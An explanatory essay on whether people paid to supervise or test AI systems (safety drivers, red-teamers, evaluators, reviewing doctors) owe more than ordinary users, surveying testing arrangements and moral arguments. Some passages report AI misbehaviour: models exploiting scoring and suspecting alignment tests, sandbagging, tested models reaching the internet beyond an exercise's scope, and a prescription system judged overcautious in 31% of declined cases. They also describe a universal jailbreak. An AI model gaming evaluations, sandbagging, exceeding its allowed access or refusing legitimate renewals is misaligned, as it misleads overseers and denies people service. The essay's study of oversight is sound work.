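# Duties of people paid to supervise AI during testing, compared with those of ordinary users

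## Who supervises AI during testing, and what a duty means here

Before an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches the public, its developer (the company that builds it) usually pays people to watch it or try to break it. Safety drivers sit in self-driving test vehicles and take over when the software fails. Pilot-programme operators oversee a system in a limited real-world trial, for instance on a shuttle route. Red-teamers try to provoke harmful or unsafe behaviour, while evaluators measure what a system can do, or how safe it is, and report the result. All of them count as paid supervisors here. An ordinary user is someone who uses a released product for their own purposes and is not paid to test it.

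Paid supervisors and ordinary users can both do harm by being careless with much the same software. The question is whether being paid to supervise it changes what a person owes. This question drew public notice in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. It applies equally to someone whose job is to test whether a chatbot can be coaxed into writing hate speech.

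### Four working days

*What's it like from the pilot seat of an autonomous truck?* (Cannon, 2021) describes the workday of Ruben Cardenas, a safety driver for Plus, a startup developing autonomous trucks. He started where the truck was parked, talking with engineers and dispatchers about what needed testing, such as merging or slowing and stopping. He then took the truck onto the highway or a closed course to collect data, which the engineers later reviewed. At Torc, another truck developer, a test starts about an hour and a half before anyone turns on the engine, with inspections, task lists and a briefing on how the vehicle and crew should behave.

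Once the vehicle is moving, the driver watches both the traffic and the software. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) described drivers working stints of about two hours, with their fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China, whose stints seldom lasted more than an hour. Their most important act was to take over by braking, accelerating or steering, which in most of the cars shut off the automation and left a record for the engineers. A driver who misses a failure may injure other road users, passengers or himself. One interviewee said that a problem sometimes appears too late for any takeover to help.

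An operator in a pilot programme also deals with passengers. In the Ann Arbor Observer's *Riding the Driverless Shuttle*, an operator named Haas handed out survey cards, listened to complaints that the shuttle was slow, and had to tell a man with a child that the rules barred children. After every shift, Haas reported unusual events, traffic, and places where the vehicle slowed for no good reason.

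Where the developer puts such an operator determines what they can stop. In September 2026 Uber and the British self-driving company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London under an approval for up to 15 vehicles. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) described the approval as a one-year trial. A licensed driver sits at the wheel of each car and can take full control, which makes that person both a safety driver and a pilot-programme operator. Tesla's robotaxi monitors in Austin, Texas, had much less control in 2025. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*, they sat in the passenger seat and could press a switch to halt the car but could not steer it. To drive it out of trouble, they had to get out, sometimes in the middle of the road, and walk round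 to the other door. By January 2026, as Hurd reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, some cars ran with no monitor inside while other cars full of monitors accompanied them.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the red-teamer's task into steps. The tester adopts the persona of a likely adversary, such as an online harasser or a sex trafficker, invents a plan to get past the system's safeguards, and then judges how harmful the output is. The persona can also be innocent, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. Some of this needs preparation, since a tester imitating a hate group has to read what the group writes. Red-teamers can end their own sessions, but they may have no say over what happens to a finding. Gillespie and colleagues note that nobody outside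 the companies can tell how many of the problems found have led to a fix. If a red-teamer overlooks a weakness, it can harm later users and whoever those users target. The work can also harm the tester, through repeated exposure to disturbing material and the guilt of spending all day thinking like an abuser.

Roughly, a red-teamer looks for failures and an evaluator estimates how often or how badly they occur, though the two jobs overlap in practice. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. The evaluator assembles a set of tasks, runs the model on each of them several times and scores the attempts. The evaluator then reads the attempts to check whether the model failed for lack of skill or because a test machine crashed. An evaluator who skips that step may report that a model is harmless when it is not, and a release committee or regulator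 who relies on the figure has little way of finding out. Evaluators can normally halt a test run, but someone else usually decides whether to halt a release.

### Monitoring and probing

Safety drivers and pilot-programme operators monitor the system. They go long stretches without having to intervene, and then may have a few seconds to notice a failure and act. Red-teamers and evaluators probe the system by provoking failures when they choose, and the value of their work depends almost entirely on reporting the results truthfully.

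A monitor fails by omission, often with the victim in view. When a prober misses a vulnerability or softens a report, the harm comes after release, to strangers, and may be impossible to trace to one tester. A duty of attention therefore fits monitoring closely, while a duty of honest reporting matters most in probing. Whether someone monitors or probes probably matters more for the ethics of the job than whether the system under test is a car or a chatbot.

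Real jobs mix the two, though. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, describes Project Rodeo, a Tesla team whose drivers trained to push the company's driving software to its limits by letting the car come close to a collision. One driver interviewed by Chu and colleagues worked for a company that wanted fewer takeovers so that engineers could see how the car misbehaved. Another had a manager who insisted on a takeover at the first sign of trouble. Waiting two more seconds would be good testing for the first driver but negligence for the second. A duty to intervene "in time" therefore means little until somebody has written down what the test is for and how much danger it may involve.

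### How the ordinary user differs

An ordinary user decides when to switch a product on, what to do with it and when to give up on it, with no test protocol to follow and no supervisor to report to. A ChatGPT user who dislikes an answer can choose to press a "thumbs down" button and pick a reason from a menu, but Gillespie and colleagues observe that it is unclear how such feedback reaches designers. A passenger in London has even less to do. According to Uber (2026), a rider matched with a Wayve car can switch to a conventional one before the Wayve car arrives.

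Owners of partly automated cars are difficult to classify, and doing so requires the levels of driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scheme, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 0 to 2 the human is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals, as a handout from the education campaign PAVE (2026) explains. At Level 3 the system drives, but the human must take over when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody needs to take over, though NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes that a Level 4 system works only within limited service areas.

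These levels describe what a finished feature should need from a person. A prototype car designed for Level 4 may still carry a safety driver who watches it constantly, because nobody yet knows whether the design works. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers such test drivers in vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, but not at Levels 1 and 2.

At Level 2, however, ordinary users do the monitoring. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. The system's crashes and failures have injured people and, in some cases, killed them. An owner using it may be doing almost the same thing with their eyes and hands as a paid safety driver, but the owner chose the trip, follows no test plan and files no report afterward. *Navigating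 Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) proposes giving these drivers meaningful ways to contribute to the system's improvement, which suggests they have few now. Both the paid supervisor and the ordinary user must watch a Level 2 car, and the dispute is over whether the paid supervisor owes anything more.

### Kinds of duty

People use the word "duty" for at least five things. A moral duty is something a person owes to others even if no rule requires it. A contractual duty comes from an agreement, typically with an employer, and a worker who breaches it can lose their job. Regulatory duties are conditions that a public authority attaches to an activity, often through a licence. If someone breaches a civil duty, chiefly the duty to take reasonable care, a person injured as a result can claim compensation. If someone breaches a criminal duty, the state can punish them.

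A single lapse can breach one or several of these duties. A safety driver who reads messages on an empty road and hits nothing has probably broken the employment contract and perhaps a traffic rule, but has injured nobody who could sue. A red-teamer who leaves an embarrassing result out of a report may breach a moral duty but not the employment contract, if the employer was happy to leave it out.

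Legal responsibility can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the city's transport authority licensed Wayve's cars as private hire vehicles, which leaves the driver legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, even while software is driving. The Chinese safety drivers were treated more harshly, losing points from their own driving licences for offences that the automated system alone had caused. One of them told Chu and colleagues that his company paid some money towards such penalties but could not restore the points. Legal responsibility alone is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor was morally at fault.

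Supervisors have duties to the public, their colleagues and their employer, and the employer owes them training, rest, accurate information about the system and some protection from harm. Employers do not always provide these things. The drivers said engineers often gave them only a rough idea of what a software update had changed, leaving the drivers to discover the rest in traffic. Gillespie and colleagues mention content warnings, breaks and the freedom to opt out of a topic as possible safeguards for red-teamers. Rival views of these jobs differ on, among other things, how far an employer's neglect excuses a supervisor's lapse.

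### Eight candidate duties

Eight duties recur in arguments about paid supervisors. Several of them also apply to users in a weaker form.

| Duty | What it asks of a person |
|---|---|
| Attention | Watch closely enough to notice a failure while there is still time to act |
| Competence | Have the skill and knowledge the task needs, and keep them current |
| Fitness for work | Do not supervise when exhausted, ill or intoxicated; ask for relief |
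| Stopping a test | Interrupt or end a test when the danger outweighs what it can teach |
| Reporting | Record failures truthfully and fully, including unwelcome ones |
| Confidentiality | Protect the developer's secrets and any details an attacker could use |
| Containment of harmful output | Keep dangerous material produced in testing from spreading |
| Disclosure of interests | Reveal any financial or personal stake that could bias a judgement |

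Some of these already appear in hiring rules. eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports that Tesla's remote operators, who assist its robotaxis, must have held a US driving licence for at least three years, keep a clean record, pass background checks and undergo drug testing. Fitness for work is harder to settle during hiring. The transport company Transdev once advertised for someone to operate a self-driving vehicle alone for six to eight hours a day at US$20 an hour. The NZ Herald reported that the company encouraged tired operators to ask for a replacement without fear of repercussion.

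These duties can also conflict. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, point out that non-disclosure agreements often conceal red teaming. A red-teamer who has signed one and then finds a serious danger that the developer ignores has to choose between keeping the agreement and meeting a wider duty to report.

### The question and three answers

When a paid supervisor and an ordinary user face the same system and the same danger, does the supervisor have any duty in the table that the user lacks, or owe a shared duty to a higher standard? If so, does the difference come from the job the supervisor accepted, or from something that merely tends to come with it?

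The second half is needed because paid supervisors differ from users in many ways besides pay. They usually have more training and better information, and they work with less finished systems. They do not always have more control. Tesla's monitor in the passenger seat could do less in an emergency than a private owner at the wheel of a Tesla. People also test AI without being paid. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers did the work of red-teamers by trying to make large language models produce harmful content.

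The role view holds that accepting a paid supervisory job creates stricter personal duties than a user has. The employer view holds that most of the duty should fall on the organisation that runs the test, and much less on the individual supervisor. The control view ties duty to what a person can foresee and control, whether or not they are paid.

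## How AI developers organise red-teaming, evaluation and pilot programmes

An AI developer's own staff do the core of its safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes the usual sequence in its report on third-party assessments. Internal teams measure whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may check or extend this work, but the Forum does not regard their assessments as a replacement for it.

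A tester's duties depend partly on the written terms of the work, which differ considerably between employees, hired experts, bounty hunters and independent laboratories.

### Staff, hired experts and crowd workers

Microsoft has had an in-house AI red team since 2018, and the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025. Anthropic's equivalent, the Frontier Red Team, studies dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. People on these teams are employees. They can work on a model throughout its development, their employment contracts govern what they may disclose, and they report their findings to colleagues, some of whom want to release the product.

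Developers hire outside red-teamers when they need languages or expertise that their staff lack. OpenAI defines the scope of each campaign, selects the people, decides which models they can use and sets the format of their final reports. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, the company worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the red-teamers had access over several months to successive versions of the model, with safeguards at different stages of completion.

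Some hired experts have the narrower job of assessing what a model can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI collected the scores by survey and used them in deciding whether to release ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red-teaming because the specialists are not attacking particular safeguards.

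Crowd workers do the least specialised red-teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 of them through online labour platforms. Anthropic gave them loose instructions to hold a conversation with an AI assistant and try to make it do or say something bad. The workers made nearly 39,000 attempts, and Anthropic published the conversations as a dataset for other researchers.

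In a bug bounty, the tester decides whether to start, and the developer pays only for a result. Researchers apply to join OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI excludes "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that produce only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take a definite step to fix them. Some bounties are more tightly controlled. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's test questions on biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

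### Independent evaluators and government institutes

Independent evaluators run their own tests. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks an AI system can complete without help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack. OpenAI named all three in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), together with two government bodies, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

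The developer usually chooses who can test its models. In December 2024 OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply for access to its next models through its programme *Early access for safety testing*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often arrange outside evaluations that no law requires. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

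Once given access, outside evaluators have more freedom than hired red-teamers. OpenAI lets independent laboratories apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the work covered deception, long periods of independent action, planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes a similar arrangement. Outside groups had access to the model for some weeks and wrote their reports independently, with Google's experts available to discuss methods and findings.

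How much an evaluator can discover depends on the access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish levels of access to the model itself:

- With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or the ability to train it further on chosen examples.
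- White-box access opens the internal workings in full, so that the evaluator can inspect and alter them.

External evaluators often get only black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues report that they had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests or re-run the ones that failed. It would be unfair to blame evaluators for missing a danger that only a longer test could have shown, but they can be expected to mention how short the test was.

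The terms are most exact about confidentiality. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published require the tester to keep secret the company's information, the terms of the agreement and the tester's own work product. Results from an unreleased model are also confidential, and publication needs OpenAI's written approval. A tester may disclose what a law or court order requires, after making reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure. The excerpts contain no similar exception for a tester who believes the public is in danger.

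OpenAI receives the findings first and often summarises them in a system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. A government institute can also report its findings to its own government. OpenAI requires suppliers to give written notice within 48 hours of learning of an actual or suspected security breach. This rule may well cover evaluators, because the published contracts also call them suppliers. It applies to compromised data and services, and sets no deadline for reporting that a model is dangerous.

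### What testers and developers ask of each other

The most detailed public instructions for evaluators are in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). Under the playbook, an evaluator should first specify the claim being tested. Evaluators need different experiments to test whether a model can break into a network if given every advantage, whether it is better at this than another model, and whether its safeguards will stop a determined attacker. The evaluator should then describe the computing and time budget and the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps.

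These details can change the result considerably. When UK AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A report giving only the low-budget score would have been accurate but understated the danger. OpenAI wants evaluators to call the score a lower bound when more effort keeps producing better results.

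The playbook also lists ways a score can be misleading. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse a task it could have done, or repeat an answer from its training data. The task may be impossible because a file is missing. The model may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI wants evaluators to read samples for such problems in every assessment.

When METR tested GPT-5.4, a first count showed the model succeeding half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the scoring, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment,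 which an evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed.

In return, OpenAI offers evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and access to the models' reasoning where they need it to detect deception. METR and Apollo have had access to this reasoning since GPT-5. OpenAI also wants anyone measuring a model's abilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This makes some sense because many users will use the model there, but it also means that a developer is influencing how outsiders measure its product. The playbook is a set of recommendations and mentions no penalty for an evaluator who ignores them or for a developer who withholds what an evaluator needs.

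The November 2025 account deals more with access and secrecy. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and work under security controls. OpenAI gives them early versions of a model, selected results from its own tests and, where necessary, a version with fewer safeguards. It offers to pay all outside assessors, whatever they find. Some decline, and may therefore work under much the same secrecy terms as paid assessors.

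Gillespie and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot trace fixes, but OpenAI's account includes a partial exception. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its worst-case experiments. The assessors recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. If developers did this routinely, testers would know whether their warnings had any effect, but OpenAI describes it for only one release and has not promised it to every red-teamer.

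The Frontier Model Forum's report covers practices that its member companies use or have considered, without saying which company does what. The Forum expects assessors to be competent in the relevant science, independent in judgement and clear about the limits of their methods. They must also show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. Developers should provide a representative version of the model and the relevant documents. For adversarial testing, they should also provide a list of known weaknesses and a clear definition of unacceptable content. The Forum says developers should share only the minimum information necessary. Charnock and colleagues would have them share more, because missing information makes it easier to overlook a dangerous ability. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer that withholds information to protect its secrets is partly responsible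 for what the evaluator then misses.

### What testers may do that users may not

Most of a red-teamer's work would breach the terms that apply to ordinary users. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 forbid users to bypass its protective measures or safety mitigations. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, from the same month, bans circumventing safety filters, though Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, among others. Microsoft's services agreement gives jailbreaking as an example of forbidden conduct. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails to obtain harmful outputs without Anthropic's prior authorisation.

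Authorised testers can attack a model's safeguards in ways for which an ordinary subscriber could lose their account. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many different requests. They used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically to malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI has also given testers of hacking and biological risks models both with and without safety mitigations.

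This permission gives the tester access to things that ordinary users never see, including a model that will not refuse requests and a collection of working attacks. It is hard to deny that someone with this access has a stricter duty of containment than a person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe. That duty seems to come from the access rather than from payment, so it would apply equally to an evaluator who had declined to be paid.

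Some authorised tests exceeded their limits in the summer of 2026. OpenAI (2026) described incidents at UK AISI and Irregular in which models being tested with reduced safeguards reached systems on the public internet outside the exercise. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic, but had not explicitly told the models how they could use it. At Irregular, a configuration mistake gave the models access. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff stopped the related tests and contained the problem within about an hour. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified OpenAI.

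The testers at both organisations acted as they should have once they knew, but the preparation was weaker. OpenAI said afterwards that it would review how it agrees on the scope of a test and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and stop conditions, and that it would introduce clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Until then, the duty to stop a test probably depended more on the testers' own judgement than on rules agreed with the developer.

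### Unpaid researchers and safe harbour

A researcher who probes a released model without an invitation falls between paid testers and ordinary users. The work resembles red-teaming and may well benefit the public, but legally the researcher is a user who has broken the terms of service. The developer can close the researcher's account, which may end the project, and in principle can sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing weaknesses. The legal commitment is not to sue them, and the technical one is to protect them from having their accounts closed. Since a developer cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker by reading prompts, it could let universities or another trusted body vouch for people in advance, and give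 anyone it suspends a fair appeal.

To qualify for a safe harbour of this kind, researchers would have to avoid harming people, respect privacy and report their findings responsibly. These duties resemble the reporting and containment duties of a paid red-teamer, even though nobody has hired the researcher. One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Having an independent body vouch for applicants reduces that risk, but favours those with university backing over talented amateurs.

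*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover far more than conventional security bugs, and a coordinating centre to pass reports to every developer affected. The centre matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

OpenAI's measures overlap only partly with these proposals. Its Safety Bug Bounty now pays for some flaws that are not conventional security bugs, but researchers have to apply, and general bypasses of its content rules are excluded unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Someone studying whether a chatbot becomes abusive in a minority language might find a problem that matters to speakers of that language but falls outside the scope. Anthropic's rule on prior authorisation similarly lets the company decide who may look for flaws.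 A bounty also differs from a safe harbour because it rewards only successful searches, and researchers who find nothing need protection too.

### Doctors reviewing AI prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews patients' prescriptions. The system's developer, Doctronic, runs an online health assistant. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular regulations to let a company test a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the pilot's terms.

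A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks up the latest version of the prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

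The paid supervisors are physicians with Utah licences, and their role shrinks as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Cases reviewed | When the doctor reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

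In the first two phases, the doctor checks whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the system took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. On paper the reviewing never ends, but after the first phase the doctor can no longer stop a routine mistake before the patient can collect the medicine. The doctor can only discover the error and try to limit the damage, except in cases that the system, a pharmacist or the patient refers for human review.

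Public descriptions of this schedule disagree. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then 10% of the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. They would check about 100 patients with a 10% sample, compared with 1,000 under the agreement. A co-founder told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. If 20,000 did, and the company followed the agreement, a doctor would have checked renewals in advance for just over 1% of patients.

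Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that Doctronic must both reach 250 patients and demonstrate consistent safety to end the first phase. The agreement specifies what will be measured, such as how often doctors and the system agree, but not the results needed to pass.

Seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. That figure is generous, because a second opinion can only raise a rate that counts approval by either doctor. The sample was also small and the doctors were Doctronic's own, though the state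 has begun an independent review.

Doctors also examined cases that the system had declined to renew, and judged 31% of those decisions too cautious. A co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. The reviewers' opinions may therefore affect patients whose cases no doctor will check beforehand, which gives the reviewers another reason to be careful.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that an outside red team had found possible weaknesses under hostile use, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical patients. The head of the state medical licensing board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members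 asked the state to suspend it.

The state refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision, but it kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. Its main reason for continuing therefore depends on individual reviewers reading renewals properly before approving them.

Yet the agreement puts most of the formal duties on the company. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and must send the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors and the system agree. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. An injured patient can still sue the company.

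The state also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the system authorised, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. This reduces doctors' ordinary responsibility for prescriptions in their name. It probably does not protect a doctor who reviews a case carelessly, since that doctor is more than the named prescriber. The American College of Physicians objected to any system that renews medicines without a physician's review and accountability at the time, because doctors sometimes notice that a patient is getting worse when the patient requests a refill.

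Patients in the pilot have very little to supervise. Doctronic must tell them that they are dealing with AI and how to complain, and they can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists are harder to classify as either users or supervisors. The company labels the renewals as AI-generated and describes the pharmacist as an additional layer of oversight, so pharmacists now supervise its system as part of their normal work, although Doctronic does not employ them.

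The agreement was signed electronically in October 2025 and runs for 12 months, so it would have expired in October 2026 unless the parties extended it. In Utah's second prescription pilot, run by Legion, physicians also review the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state approved three more pilots in October 2026. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) lists University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organisations that will test tools and report back.

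### Written duties and assumed ones

The table below shows how the eight candidate duties apply to each of these roles. "Binding" means a contract, licence or set of terms imposes the duty. "Guidance" means a developer or industry body recommends it. "Assumed" means the work depends on the duty, but the published terms don't state it. Individual contracts may require more. The evaluator column includes government institutes, whose staff also have duties to their own government.

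Nearly all testers have a binding duty of confidentiality, which mainly protects the developer. Developers almost always just assume that testers are fit for work and will disclose any conflicts of interest, even though these duties help protect the public from tired or biased testers.

| Duty | Hired red-teamer | Bounty participant | Outside evaluator | Reviewing doctor in Utah | Ordinary user of a chatbot |
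|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Assumed | Not expected | Guidance: read samples in every assessment | Binding: review every case in the first two phases | Not expected |
| Competence | Assumed: the developer selects for it | Assumed: researchers apply | Guidance | Binding: Utah licence and training in the programme | Not expected |
| Fitness for work | Assumed | Not expected | Assumed | Assumed | Not expected |
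| Stopping a test | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed: OpenAI began reviewing stop conditions in August 2026 | Binding in the first phase, when the doctor can withhold approval | Not expected |
| Reporting | Binding: the developer sets the report format | Binding if the participant wants payment | Guidance, in detail | Binding on the company; assumed for the doctor | Voluntary |
| Confidentiality | Binding where the tester signs a non-disclosure agreement | Binding in OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty | Binding | Binding: patient privacy | Not expected |
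| Containment of harmful output | Assumed, beyond any confidentiality terms | Binding in the biology bounty, through confidentiality | Binding for unreleased models, through confidentiality | Does not arise | Binding: no bypassing of safeguards |
| Disclosure of interests | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed: guidance asks only for independence | Assumed | Not expected |

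## The view that paid supervisors owe more than users

The role view builds on an ordinary belief about jobs. A sunbather may fall asleep on a crowded beach, but the lifeguard on duty may not, even if the sunbather is the better swimmer. Supporters of the role view regard supervising an AI system under test as a job of the same kind. Their argument, put as strongly as possible, runs as follows:

1. The supervisor agreed to do the task and could have turned it down.
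2. The developer picked the supervisor from among other applicants and trained them for the task.
3. The supervisor knows that the system is unproven, because the point of a test is to find out whether it works.
4. The supervisor has authority to intervene, for instance by braking, withholding approval or reporting a fault.
5. The test endangers people who never agreed to it, such as pedestrians.
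6. A person who has this preparation, knowledge and authority, and who agreed to use them, owes those people more care than someone who simply uses a product.

Some real jobs do not fit this description well. Tesla's monitors in Austin could halt the car but not steer it, and a driver who badly needs the wages is not entirely free to decline the job, even if they agreed to it.

The argument depends largely on the danger to bystanders. Medical researchers normally have to ask people before exposing them to an experimental risk. A company testing an automated car cannot ask everyone who might cross the road, so it instead puts a person in the car to stop the experiment from hurting them. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), the UK standard for trial safety, applies where a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle monitors it continuously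 and can intervene. If that person stops watching, the company loses one of its main grounds for claiming that the trial is safe.

However, owners of partly automated cars also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and some owners know a good deal about the software's faults. Training, knowledge and authority could justify a stricter duty for anyone who had them, employed or not. The role view adds the claim that accepting the job matters in itself. Without that claim, the role view is hard to distinguish from the control view.

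### Whether accepting a job can create a duty

Philosophers distinguish natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, from special obligations, which a person owes only to particular people (see Diane Jeske, "Special Obligations," *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*). Everyone has a natural duty not to run over a pedestrian through carelessness. If a safety driver owes the pedestrian more than an ordinary motorist does, the extra duty needs another source, and the most familiar candidate is a promise.

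Michael Hardimon, in *Role Obligations* (1994), traces such duties to the role itself. He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to a position in an institution, such as judge, teacher or parent. The position's function determines what the requirement is, and the position also gives the requirement its force. People are born into some roles, such as daughter or citizen. Other roles are contractual, and someone who signs on to one accepts all its obligations, including some that nobody mentioned beforehand. On this account, a safety driver whose contract never refers to sleep still has an obligation to arrive rested, because a drowsy driver cannot fulfill the position's function.

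A. John Simmons replied in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that institutions cannot create moral duties simply by assigning tasks to positions. Whether someone in a position is morally bound to do its tasks depends on something outside the institution's rules, such as consent or fairness. For example, if a red-teamer's job description included leaving the most embarrassing findings out of reports, accepting the job would not give the red-teamer a moral duty to omit them.

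Safety drivers choose their job, so Simmons could allow that their agreement to do it binds them. A harder problem is that they made this agreement with their employer. Breaking a promise normally wrongs the person it was made to, but a pedestrian was promised nothing and may not know the contract exists.

I think the best answer is reliance.

A safety driver takes the place of other protection, much as a lifeguard does. When a lifeguard is on duty, swimmers venture further out and the beach's managers send nobody else, so a lifeguard who falls asleep may leave swimmers worse off than an empty chair with a warning sign would. Similarly, the company puts unproven software on the road because someone is at the wheel, and would otherwise have to keep the car on a test track or find another driver. By taking the seat, the driver helps create the danger, which gives pedestrians a claim on the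 driver's care that does not depend on the driver's contract with the company.

The same reasoning applies to probing. Nobody relies on a ChatGPT user to ask about explosives, but if a red-teamer agrees to cover explosives and then skips them, colleagues will wrongly believe that somebody has checked. This would also happen if the red-teamer were a volunteer. Pay is good evidence that a person has accepted a task and that others depend on it, but it does not create the duty.

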